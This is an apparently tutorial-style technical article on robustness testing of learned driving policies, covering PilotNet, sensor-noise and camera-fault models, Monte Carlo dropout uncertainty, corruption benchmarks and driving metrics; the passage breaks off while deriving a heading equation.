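# Testing Learned Driving Policies with Sensor Noise and Dropout Uncertainty

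## What is being tested: a driving policy, its sensors and its uncertainty

A driving policy is a function that maps sensor input, such as camera images, to driving commands or a planned path. In a learned driving policy, this function is a neural network trained on examples of driving rather than a set of rules written by engineers. Robustness tests check whether the policy still drives acceptably when its input gets worse, for instance when the picture is noisy, the lens is dirty or the road looks unlike anything in the training data. One way to test this is to disturb the sensor input and measure how the driving changes. Another is to estimate how uncertain the network's output is using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Both methods are easiest to follow on a small network that only turns a picture of the road into a steering angle.

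### Learning to steer from recorded driving

The usual example of a learned driving policy is PilotNet, which NVIDIA began building in 2015. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes the first version, called DAVE-2. It is trained by imitation learning. A person drives while the car records each camera image with the steering wheel's position, and training adjusts the network until its output for each image is close to what the driver did. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN had already used this method to steer a vehicle on public roads in 1989, with a far smaller network. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., 2020) calls imitation the dominant approach to driving with a single network.

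NVIDIA put three cameras behind the windshield and read the steering angle from the car's internal data network. By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in clear, foggy, snowy and rainy weather. It kept only stretches in which the driver stayed in one lane, sampled ten frames per second, and overrepresented curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Each frame is labelled with 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 200 metres has a label of size 0.005, and the sign gives the direction. On a straight road, where r would be infinite, the label is zero. PilotNet's output is therefore a curvature that the car converts into a wheel position, though most later work calls it a steering angle.

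Training minimises the mean squared error between the network's output f(x) and the recorded command y over N frames:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

Good drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back. NVIDIA added examples using images from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated images, each paired with a command that would return the car to its place within two seconds. The team drew the sizes of the shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation it had measured in human drivers. The software computes each shifted view as if everything below the horizon lay on flat ground, which distorts poles, trees and other cars.

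The network is small, with about 250,000 adjustable parameters in nine layers. Its input is a colour image 66 pixels high and 200 wide. The first layer is fixed and rescales the pixel values. Five convolutional layers follow, each sliding small filters across the image and recording where their patterns occur. The first three use 5 by 5 filters that move two pixels at a time, and the last two use 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time. Without padding at the edges, the image shrinks from 66 by 200 to 31 by 98, then 14 by 47, 5 by 22, 3 by 20 and finally 1 by 18. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, then reduce the result to a single steering value.

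Some parts of the image affect the steering output much more than others. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, located the regions with the strongest influence, typically lane markings, road edges and the lower parts of parked cars. When they shifted only those regions sideways in 200 test images, the steering output changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background changed it far less. A smear of dirt over a lane line is therefore presumably a harder test than the same smear over a distant hedge.

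A network can predict the steering angle as a continuous number, which is called regression, or choose it from a fixed list, which is called classification. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, built both versions from the PilotNet design for a simulator whose steering runs from -25 to +25 degrees. Their classifier divides this range into 200 bins of 0.25 degrees and assigns each bin a probability. Its training loss, the cross-entropy, depends only on the probability assigned to the correct bin.

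The single answer that minimizes squared error is the average of the plausible ones, so at a fork where half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, the network's best answer points between the two roads. A classifier can put half its probability on each branch, but cross-entropy ignores the distance between bins. It penalizes probability on the neighbouring bin as much as probability on a bin 40 degrees away.

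### What "robust" has to specify

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds for robustness, and that a technical standard already in use in Europe describes it as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test a system under every circumstance. Tamponi and colleagues instead propose asking what has to stay stable and against which changes.

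Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, the modifier is the thing that changes, the domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target is still acceptable. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if

$$d\left(T,\; T|_{do(M=m)}\right) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D$$

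Here d measures the distance between the undisturbed and the disturbed target, and do(M = m) means that the tester sets the modifier to the value m, for example by adding noise to a camera image, instead of waiting for that value to occur.

A testable claim about a driving policy might be that, on a stated set of highway routes, camera noise up to a stated strength never moves the car more than half a metre from the line it would otherwise have taken. Changing any part of this claim can change the verdict. If the target is instead the steering angle in each frame, a brief twitch of three degrees may count as a failure even though the car barely moves in its lane. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly notes that the result of any robustness analysis depends on how "small" and "perturbation" are defined. It also distinguishes local robustness, which concerns deviations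 around one given input, from global robustness, which covers combinations of several deviations.

The formula covers every disturbance in the domain, but a test can try only a finite number of them. Passing tests therefore support the claim without proving it, though a single failure is enough to refute it. Stability also doesn't guarantee good driving. A network that outputs "straight ahead" for every image has a perfectly stable steering angle under any noise, but it will leave the road at the first bend. This is why Tamponi and colleagues start from a system whose performance under normal conditions is already known. For driving, it is also a reason to set an absolute limit, such as staying inside the lane, alongside the limit on change.

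### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A disturbed image can lead to a bad steering command for quite different reasons, and the literature sorts them into two kinds of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, define data uncertainty, which they call aleatoric, as noise inherent in the observations. A grainy night image is a driving example. Where the grain hides the lane line, the picture no longer contains the information needed to place the car exactly, and further recordings with the same camera will not put it back. (A better camera might.)

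Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited training data and shrinks as the data grow. Michelmore and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on highways and then shown a dirt track. The image may be sharp, but the network still outputs a steering angle as it would for any other image, and a tester can't tell from the angle alone that the training data had no such road.

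*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem at a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. The team had tuned PilotNet on recordings made on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. The driving got worse when the sun came out, and the car failed to stay in its lane when the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track. Retraining on site with the new lighting and trackside objects fixed both problems. Nobody measured uncertainty, but model uncertainty should expose faults like these, which disappear with more data.

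Data uncertainty and model uncertainty can rise together. A grainy night image, for example, is both noisy and unfamiliar to a network trained only on daylight images. Adding noise to a test image may therefore raise both kinds of uncertainty, depending on what the training set contained.

The form of the output decides how much of this a network can express at all. As *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) explains, a classifier's probabilities can carry data uncertainty, because an ambiguous image spreads them over several answers, whereas a regression network with a single output has nowhere to put it. The remedy that Kendall and Gal use is a second output, a variance σ², with the loss for each image changed to

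$$\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2\sigma(x)^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma(x)^2$$

Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong angle but increases the logarithmic term in the loss, so the network lowers its total loss by predicting a large variance only where its errors tend to be large. It learns to do this without images labelled as uncertain.

Neither output measures model uncertainty. A classifier can give one steering bin a very high probability on an image far from anything in its training data, and Kendall and Gal warn that data uncertainty alone cannot identify such images.

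### Dropout of units and dropout of sensors

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general pattern. At each training step, the software sets a new random selection of the network's units to zero. The dropout rate is the probability that a unit is set to zero, though some papers state the probability that it is kept. In a layer of 100 units with a dropout rate of 0.05, about five are zero at any step, and the software scales up the rest by 1/0.95 to keep the total signal at about the same level. Because any unit may be zero, the network has to spread what it learns across many units. In normal use dropout is off, and the same image always gives the same steering angle. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time, runs the same image repeatedly and estimates uncertainty from the spread of the angles.

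The 2016 description of PilotNet lists nine layers, none of which is a dropout layer. Michelmore and colleagues added dropout after every layer except the first and the last. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, inserted a dropout layer between each pair of layers. Both studies' results apply to these altered networks, which may well drive a little differently from the original.

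Sensor dropout is the loss of all data from a sensor, either because the sensor has failed or because a tester has cut it off. It disturbs the policy's input, as noise, blur and glare do. Dropout of units, despite the similar name, disturbs the network and leaves the input unchanged. A policy with only one camera has nothing to steer by once that camera is gone. Removing one camera is a more useful test for a policy with six, because the other five may or may not make up for the loss.

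### Recorded frames and driven roads

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded frames, and its output has no effect on the next frame. The tester compares each predicted angle with the human driver's. Such tests are quick and exactly repeatable, but they don't show whether the policy can cope with the situations its own driving produces. This is what makes driving difficult for an imitator because, as Tampuu and colleagues point out, an expert's recordings contain the situations that the expert's driving produced. Small errors can carry the car to places that the training data never covered, where larger errors follow. For example, a one-degree heading error left uncorrected for four seconds at 15 metres per second moves the car about one metre sideways, though it looks harmless in a table of average errors.

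A closed-loop test lets the policy drive, so each error changes its later input. The test can run on a road, in a synthetic simulator, or in a simulator that uses recorded video. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA used recorded video, altering every frame to show the view from wherever the network's steering had taken the virtual car. If the car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back.

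Closed-loop results can still mislead if the simulated images are flawed. In mid-2019 the team found that new versions of PilotNet scored better and better in the successor to that simulator but became less stable on the road. The first clue was that networks trained only to keep their lane performed perfect lane changes in simulation when the human driver had changed lanes in the recording. The flat-ground assumption causes distortions that reveal how far the virtual car is from the recorded path, and the networks had learned to use them to follow the human's path instead of the road.

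To measure the effect, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same highway route twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right, and checked how far the simulated car shifted towards the same side. On their scale, 0% means no shift towards the human's path and 100% means copying it completely. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%. Networks trained on lane centres that people had marked by hand scored below 5%, and they drove very well on the road. This case is relevant to tests that disturb images in a simulator, because an artificial disturbance may also leave traces that a network can exploit.

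### The usual test objects, and the two questions

From about 2016 to 2020, work of this kind usually tested small steering networks. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) lists several designs similar to PilotNet. Researchers still test such networks. Grewal and colleagues, for example, ran their 2024 experiments on DAVE-2 networks in the simulator of the online-education company Udacity. These networks need little compute to train, and because each has one image as input and one number as output, it is easy to see what changed.

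Driving research has since moved to larger planners that combine several sensors and output a path. By 2020 PilotNet also produced a trajectory, made of points one metre apart, because a steering angle alone does not determine a real car's path (the road's slope and surface matter too), does not show where the car will go next, and is hard to combine with obstacle detection. With one front camera and no lidar, radar or maps, the best version averaged about 500 kilometres of highway driving between human takeovers, and NVIDIA recommended the approach as one component of a system with more sensors. Findings from steering networks do not necessarily apply to planners. Even "disagreement" between two runs needs a new definition when each output is a whole path.

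For either kind of policy, the test checks whether the car still drives safely when the input is disturbed and, if it doesn't, whether the uncertainty rises. A policy that drives unsafely on disturbed input can still be usable if its uncertainty rises, because a monitor could then slow the car or call for a human in time. The worst result is a car that leaves its lane while the uncertainty stays low. Uncertainty that also rises where the car drives well is a lesser fault, but it produces false alarms, and a driver who gets too many will start ignoring them.

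## Choosing the sensor perturbations

A test may miss a policy that leaves its lane if the tester disturbs the input in the wrong way. Gaussian noise imitates only a small part of what goes wrong with a real camera, though many testers start with it because it takes one line of code. It is better to pick a physical fault first, then decide how to model it, how strong to make it and how it should change from frame to frame.

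### Which fault to imitate

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) uses a method from reliability engineering to list how each part of a vehicle camera can fail and how each failure affects the output. It divides the camera into five parts: the lens, the body, the Bayer filter (a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the pixels), the image sensor, and the image signal processor, which turns the sensor's raw values into a finished picture.

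Most of the faults on their list arise at the lens. It can be out of focus, scratched, dirty, wet, iced over or fogged. It can also produce flare, and a broken shutter or iris can make the picture too dark or too bright. The image sensor can have dead pixels, dark stripes or specks of dust. Very rarely, the laser of a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with pulses of light) damages the image sensor and leaves bright lines. The processor can fail to remove noise, correct colours or sharpen edges. Water in the camera body, an electrical overload or a failed processor can leave the camera with no picture.

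Some faults look alike in the image, so one perturbation can represent several of them. Ceccarelli and Secci used blur to represent a failed vibration damper, and dirt on the lens to represent dust on the sensor. In their tests of object detectors, they also left out every fault that produces no image. A test of a driving policy should include those faults, because the car is still moving when the images stop.

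The method normally ends by ranking faults by risk, which combines how often they occur with how severe they are. Ceccarelli and Secci could not do this because they had no reference data. Without fault frequencies, a policy's average score over a list of faults does not estimate how well the policy will perform on the road.

### Photon noise and read-out noise

The simplest noise model adds an independent random number to each input value x_i:

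$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + s\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The additive Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation s everywhere in the picture, and the software clips results outside the valid range. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) notes that most denoising algorithms ignore how real noise depends on brightness, and that their evaluations use artificial noise of this uniform kind.

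Real noise depends on brightness because light arrives as separate photons. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average will collect about 10 more or fewer in a given exposure, since the variance of such a count equals its mean. The electronics that read out the pixel add noise of their own, even in complete darkness. Together they give signal-dependent noise:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sqrt{a\,x_i + b}\;\varepsilon_i$$

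Here a sets the photon noise and b the read-out noise. *Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* (2020) uses this model and notes that both parameters change with the sensor's gain (the ISO setting) and differ between sensors even at the same ISO. *Feature-Align Network with Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Denoising* (2021) describes applying the model by choosing realistic values of a and b for the sensor, drawing a noise sample for each pixel, adding it to the clean image and clipping the result.

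The model is still an approximation. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) reports that measured read-out noise has more extreme values than a Gaussian, and that whole rows of pixels share an offset, which shows up as faint horizontal stripes. *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) adds fixed-pattern noise, dark current, rounding to whole numbers and several other sources that do not depend on the light. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) samples the light-independent noise from real frames taken with all light blocked, instead of modelling each source separately. This keeps the stripes and the extreme values, and leaves only the photon noise to compute from a formula.

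### Getting the noise level from a data sheet or a calibration

Data sheets for industrial cameras often follow Standard 1288 of the European Machine Vision Association. In its linear version, EMVA (2021) describes a pixel with a few measured quantities. The system gain K is the number of digital units per electron, σ_d is the dark noise in electrons, and σ_q is the rounding noise, whose variance is 1/12 of a squared unit. Since the variance of the electron count equals its mean, the variance of the pixel value y is

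$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_q^2 + K\,(\mu_y - \mu_{\text{dark}})$$

where μ_y is the mean pixel value and μ_dark its mean in darkness. After subtracting the dark level and dividing by the largest pixel value M, a is K/M and b is (K²σ_d² + σ_q²)/M².

Suppose a sensor outputs values from 0 to 4,095, with a gain of 0.4 units per electron and a dark noise of 3 electrons. The noise has a standard deviation of about 6.4 units in a shadow 100 units above the dark level and about 32 units on a bright road surface at 2,500 units. The noise is five times as large on the road surface, but it is 1.3% of the signal there and 6.4% in the shadow, so no single value of s fits both.

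Without a data sheet, the tester can measure the camera's noise. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* describes photographing an evenly lit surface at several brightness levels and plotting the variance of the pixel values against their mean. The points lie on a line whose slope is the gain. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) describes a similar fit for one ISO setting, and notes that the noise parameters are usually unknown for video from an unknown source. Public driving datasets often have this problem.

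These values describe raw sensor data, whereas a steering network usually receives a processed image. EMVA rules out its linear model for cameras that interpolate colours, remove noise or sharpen edges before output, because each of these steps makes the noise in neighbouring pixels dependent. The tester should therefore add noise at the data-sheet level to the raw image, then run that image through the camera's normal processing. If the tester adds the noise after processing instead, both its level and its spatial pattern will be wrong.

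The recorded image also contains some noise already. Say a tester wants to imitate dusk by multiplying a daytime raw image by a factor c below 1. This multiplies the existing noise variance by c², giving c²(ax + b), but a photograph really taken in that light would have a variance of acx + b. The tester has to add the difference:

$$a\,c(1-c)\,x + b\,(1-c^2)$$

If photon noise is the only noise, darkening an image to a quarter of its brightness (c = 1/4) without adding noise leaves it with half the noise standard deviation of a real photograph at that light level. *Rawgment* (2022), a method for training recognition networks on raw images, accounts for the existing noise and adds only what is missing. It uses a Gaussian noise model instead of a more detailed one because the sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances.

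### Why independent pixel noise is a weak test

Even correctly calibrated noise disturbs a steering network less than its appearance suggests. PilotNet's input has 66 × 200 × 3 = 39,600 values. Let g_i be the gradient of the steering output f with respect to input value i, meaning how far the output moves per unit change in that value. For a small disturbance n,

$$f(x+n) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i n_i$$

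If the n_i are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the change in output is

$$s\sqrt{\sum_{i} g_i^2} = s\,\lVert g\rVert$$

which is s times the length of the gradient. Pixels that push the steering left and pixels that push it right largely cancel out.

If every value rises by the same amount s, as it might under faint stray light, the output changes by s times the sum of the gradients. When all 39,600 gradients have the same value γ, this uniform shift moves the output by sγN, or 39,600sγ, while noise moves it by about sγ√N, or 199sγ. The shift therefore moves the steering about 199 times as far, even though it changes each pixel by no more than the noise typically does.

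This is an idealised upper limit. The sum of the gradient's components is at most √N times the gradient's length, and it reaches that limit only when all the components are equal. In a real steering network some components are positive and some negative, so the effects of a uniform shift may cancel almost completely and change the output less than noise does. For any gradient, there is a pattern of the same overall size that achieves the full factor of √N, but it has to be proportional to the gradient at every pixel, which normally takes a deliberate attack. The approximation also fails for large disturbances, where the network's response is no longer close to linear.

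Real faults lie between independent noise and a uniform shift. When groups of k input values share the same error, and the gradients are again equal, the output moves √k times as far as under independent noise. With three colours per pixel, a row offset shared by 200 pixels has k = 600 and a factor of about 24, and blotches 10 pixels square have k = 300 and a factor of about 17. Testers should therefore try dirt, glare and stripes before pixel noise. Leftover noise that the camera's processor has smeared into blotches may also be worse than the original grain.

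In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) ran a DAVE-2-style network on recorded frames. They found a mean squared steering error of 0.10 or less for Gaussian, Poisson, impulse and speckle noise, compared with 2.66 for snowflakes, though the severity levels may not be comparable.

### Blur, light and dirt on the lens

Defocus spreads each point of the scene over a small disc, and motion during the exposure smears it into a streak. Ceccarelli and Secci modelled blur by replacing each pixel with the average of a square around it, from 1 by 1 up to 25 by 25 pixels. (A 1 by 1 average leaves the picture as it was, so the weakest of their 25 levels is no blur at all.)

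A tester can calculate the length of a motion streak. A camera that spreads 60 degrees over 1,280 pixels has about 21 pixels per degree. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second and the exposure lasts 1/40 of a second, the view rotates by half a degree and distant objects smear over about 11 pixels. When the car drives straight ahead, the streaks instead point away from the spot it is heading for and grow longer towards the edges of the picture.

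Photographers measure exposure in stops, each of which doubles or halves the light. An error of e stops multiplies raw values by 2^e and clips any that exceed the maximum. Clipping is the most harmful part, because a white lane line and pale concrete that both exceed the maximum become the same white. Ceccarelli and Secci instead scaled the finished picture, with factors from 0 (black) to 15 (almost white). This is simpler, but a finished picture has usually been through a tone curve, so doubling its values is not the same as doubling the light.

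Glare adds stray light over part of the picture, and flare adds a line of coloured spots. Ceccarelli and Secci placed flare at a random position and angle. On a road, the sun's direction determines the position and angle, so a random choice can produce flare that the sun could not cause.

Dirt is easiest to imitate with photographs of real dirt. Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026), in *PriorEye*, tested several driving planners and used transparent overlays captured from a real camera to disturb the input of one of them. The overlays showed fingerprints, handprints, frost, mild mud and heavy mud. For all but the handprints they used alpha compositing, which mixes the scene x with the overlay o according to the opacity α at each pixel:

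$$\tilde{x}_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,x_i + \alpha_i\,o_i$$

An α of 1 hides the scene completely, and an α of 0.3 leaves it at 70% strength. The formula for handprints adds the overlay to the scene, which brightens it as a greasy film does in sunlight. Neither formula models refraction, so neither reproduces the distorted copy of the road that appears in a water drop.

### Frozen frames, lost cameras and lidar faults

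When a camera stops sending pictures, the policy's next input depends on the software between the camera and the policy. Some software repeats the last frame, some passes on a black image, and some sends nothing, so the test should reproduce what the vehicle's own software does. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) write in *RoboDriveVLM* that an earlier suite, RoboBEV, added temporal loss and camera damage to the usual image corruptions.

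A frozen camera feed is hard to detect because the image itself looks normal. At 30 metres per second, a frame that is half a second old shows the road as it was 15 metres back. A network that processes one frame at a time will keep producing the same steering angle and uncertainty as when the frame was new. Only a check on timestamps or on change between frames can catch this.

When a policy uses several cameras, the tester has to decide which ones to remove. With six cameras, there are six ways to lose one and 15 ways to lose two, few enough to test them all. Losing the front camera on a motorway is a very different fault from losing a side camera at a junction, so an average over all the cases is not very informative.

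Lidar produces a cloud of points, each a measured position in space, so its faults look different. Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 31 lidar perturbations. The list includes removing some of the laser beams, cutting out regions, thinning the points, interference between sensors, random errors in the points' positions, ghost objects, and a shift or rotation of the whole cloud, as after a knock to the mounting. For fog, rain and snow they used a simple model in which a point at distance d survives with probability

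$$P(d) = e^{-\alpha d}$$

With α = 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at 10 metres remain, but only 37% at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. The model also adds false points close to the car to imitate reflections from water drops and snowflakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues needed a model this simple because they perturbed the data while the car was moving and allowed at most 200 milliseconds for each point cloud. Two existing snowfall models took about 22 and 36 seconds on average. The limit for camera frames was 33 milliseconds, because a slower perturbation would delay the images and so add another fault.

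Weather affects every sensor at once, so Liao and colleagues applied fog, snow, rain, motion blur and brightness to the camera and lidar together. They applied darkness only to the cameras, because lidar emits its own light. If a test adds fog to the camera alone, the policy can rely on clear lidar data that it would not have in real fog.

### How a fault changes from frame to frame

Two perturbations that look identical in a single frame can affect a drive differently. Suppose a fault causes a random steering error in each frame, independent of the last. Averaging over the 30 frames of one second reduces the error by a factor of √30, to about 18% of the error in one frame. If the fault instead pushes the steering the same way in every frame, the average error doesn't shrink and the car drifts to one side. Dirt on a lens stays in place between frames, so a tester who draws a new dirt pattern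 for every frame lets the errors average out and makes the test too easy. Reusing one noise pattern for a whole clip is the opposite mistake, because EMVA's model assumes that the noise in each image is independent of the noise in the next.

| Fault | How to state its strength | What it does over time |
|---|---|---|
| Photon and read-out noise | a and b at a given gain | New random values in every frame |
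| Dead pixels, fixed-pattern noise | Number of pixels, size of the offset | Stays the same |
| Motion blur | Streak length in pixels of the original frame | Follows the car's speed and turning |
| Wrong exposure | Stops | Jumps at a tunnel mouth, then recovers |
| Glare | Direction and brightness of the light source | Moves across the picture as the car turns |
| Dirt or scratches | Area covered and opacity | Stays in place on the lens |
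| Raindrops | Number and size | Build up, run and vanish with each wipe |
| Frozen image | Seconds | One frame repeats, then the view jumps |
| Lost camera | Which camera and when | Usually lasts until a restart |
| Fog on lidar | α per metre | Different points vanish in each sweep |

### Corruption suites and their severity levels

A tester can use a ready-made suite of perturbations instead of designing each one. Most of these suites are modelled on one from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This makes 75 versions of the test. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Some vary randomly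 even at a fixed severity level, so each image gets a different pattern of fog, for example.

The levels do not mean the same thing for different corruptions. As Hendrycks and Dietterich note, fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They compensate by adding up a classifier's error rates E over the five levels of corruption c and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

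$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A score below 1 means fewer errors than AlexNet. The score allows a fair comparison between classifiers, but it doesn't measure how common level 3 fog is or how many metres of visibility it leaves.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built sequences of more than 30 frames from single photographs. In the noise sequences, each frame is the original picture with a little fresh noise added. In most of the others, each frame slightly alters the one before, for instance by shifting the picture sideways by one pixel. These sequences are more like video than separate images are, but they are still not recordings of a moving scene.

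*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) adapts this design to driving video. It has 10 clean clips from a camera inside a car in Michigan, each 128 frames or about 4.3 seconds long. It applies 12 camera degradations at five severities to each clip, giving 600 corrupted clips. The degradations are fog, rain, snow, glare, motion blur, defocus, an obstructed lens, low light, sensor noise, overexposure, underexposure and JPEG compression. Each corrupted frame lines up pixel for pixel with its clean original, so a tester can run a policy on both and compare the outputs.

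Aher acknowledges that the dataset's ten clips, recorded on two days with one camera, cover few roads and little natural weather. The dataset also has no lidar data. Its five severity levels are 0.08 (barely perceptible), 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 (severe). These numbers have no unit, but the metadata also gives the settings behind them, such as blur size or exposure shift.

DRIVE-C also gives each clip a "sensor health" score, which is calculated from the severity and falls steadily as severity rises. Aher takes this fall as confirmation that the score is well ordered, but it results from how the score is calculated. A network that estimated sensor health from the pictures did poorly on several degradations. For sensor noise, its estimates had a correlation of -0.16 with the official scores.

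The suite that Lambertenghi and colleagues used has 41 camera perturbations, again with five levels. It covers glare and raindrops, but also zigzag patterns, outlines drawn by an edge detector and blends of two images. No camera fault produces the last three, so they should not count towards a claim about faults on the road, though they may reveal something about the network.

### Where testers go wrong

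The most common weakness is a severity scale without physical meaning. To specify the domain in Freiesleben and Grote's definition, a robustness claim needs a range of conditions that someone could check on a car, such as "motion streaks of up to 11 pixels in the original frame" rather than "up to level 3". A higher level is also not always harder for the policy. In the offline runs of Lambertenghi and colleagues, the steering error peaked at an intermediate level for two of the camera perturbations.

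A test is also less informative when the network has trained on the same perturbation. If it trained on Gaussian noise, for example, a test with Gaussian noise mainly shows that it learned that noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their suite, ask researchers who do it to say so, and provide four extra corruptions for use during development. Ordinary image augmentation can also overlap with a test, so Ceccarelli and Secci listed the augmentation used to train each of their object detectors; one had trained with random changes in brightness and contrast. Lambertenghi and colleagues added perturbed images to their training set, then tested the new network with real mud, raindrops and sunlight, which is a much better check than repeating the same synthetic effects.

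Adding noise after an image is shrunk, rather than before, can make the noise reaching the network several times stronger. Suppose the software shrinks an image of 800 by 264 pixels to PilotNet's 200 by 66 by averaging blocks of 4 by 4. Each new pixel is the mean of 16 old ones, so the standard deviation of independent noise falls to a quarter of its original value. A tester who adds the camera's noise after the shrinking therefore gives the network four times as much noise as the camera would. Shrinking weakens blotches, stripes and glare much less, which is another reason to prefer them.

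Aher reduced the DRIVE-C clips from 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,280 by 720 before adding noise to each pixel, so the noise levels apply to the smaller images and don't represent noise at the sensor. Image size can also change the result of a comparison. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier paper on the ImageNet suite, found that tests on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

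Some images are too degraded for any driver to use. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as running from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), an image-model benchmark unrelated to driving, left out their highest level because it often completely hides the object. For a driving test, people can set the limit by trying to mark the lane in the degraded frames. Beyond the point where they fail, a wrong steering angle is not evidence against the policy. Those frames are still useful for checking the monitor, which should raise an alarm whenever the picture is black.

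## Measuring how the driving changes

Testers usually measure how much a disturbance worsens the driving by the steering error, the distance from the lane centre, the jerkiness of the ride, the share of the route completed and the number of collisions. These measures can rank disturbances differently. In a 2026 road test by Lambertenghi and colleagues, a camera filter that produced one of the smaller steering errors on recorded images caused a collision, while synthetic raindrops produced eight times that error and the car still finished the route.

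### What each measure captures

| Measure | How to compute it | When a good value misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | Mean squared or largest difference from a reference angle | Small errors all push the car the same way |
| Distance from lane centre | Mean or largest sideways distance from a reference path | The average leaves out runs that ended in a crash |
| Steering jitter | Mean change from one steering command to the next | The car leaves its lane smoothly |
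| Route completion | Share of the route driven before a failure | The car finishes after swerving into the other lane |
| Collision rate | Collisions per run or per kilometre | The car stands still |

The reference for the steering error can be the human driver's command or the network's own output on the clean image. Comparing with the human shows how accurate the network still is, and comparing with the clean output shows how far the disturbance moved it. Lambertenghi and colleagues did the latter:

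$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(\tilde{x}_i)-f(x_i)\right)^2$$

Cross-track error is the car's distance from the lane centre. A car 1.8 metres wide crosses the edge of a 3.5-metre lane once this error exceeds 0.85 metres, so the largest error in a run matters more than the mean. For a street without lane markings, Lambertenghi and colleagues built a reference region from three normal drives and measured how far the car strayed from it.

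Steering jitter depends on how often the policy sends a command. If the steering turns steadily through 3 degrees in one second, the change per command is 0.3 degrees at 10 commands a second and 0.1 degrees at 30. Jitter values from two systems are therefore comparable only at the same command rate.

Benchmarks for larger systems usually measure jerkiness from the car's motion. nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners, compares six quantities with limits based on human driving. They include acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and yaw rate (how fast the car turns). Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, adapts this check by cutting each drive into one-second pieces and reporting the share of pieces in which every value stays within its limit. A stationary car always passes, and *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues,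 2026) found that across eight driving models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent standing still.

The code also used a rate of 10 measurements a second, although the simulator records 20, which doubled the calculated jerk. Even with the correct rate, every second a car spends stopped still counts as comfortable. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort per metre driven instead, the correlation fell to 0.06. The same flaw would distort a robustness test, since a policy that stops in fog would appear to give a smoother ride in fog than in sunshine.

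A stationary car also has no collisions with parked cars, so a collision rate needs a completion rate beside it.

### Why steering error on recordings can mislead

A steering error first turns the car, and the wrong heading then carries it sideways. For a car with speed v, wheelbase L (the distance between the axles) and front wheels turned by an angle δ, the heading ψ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

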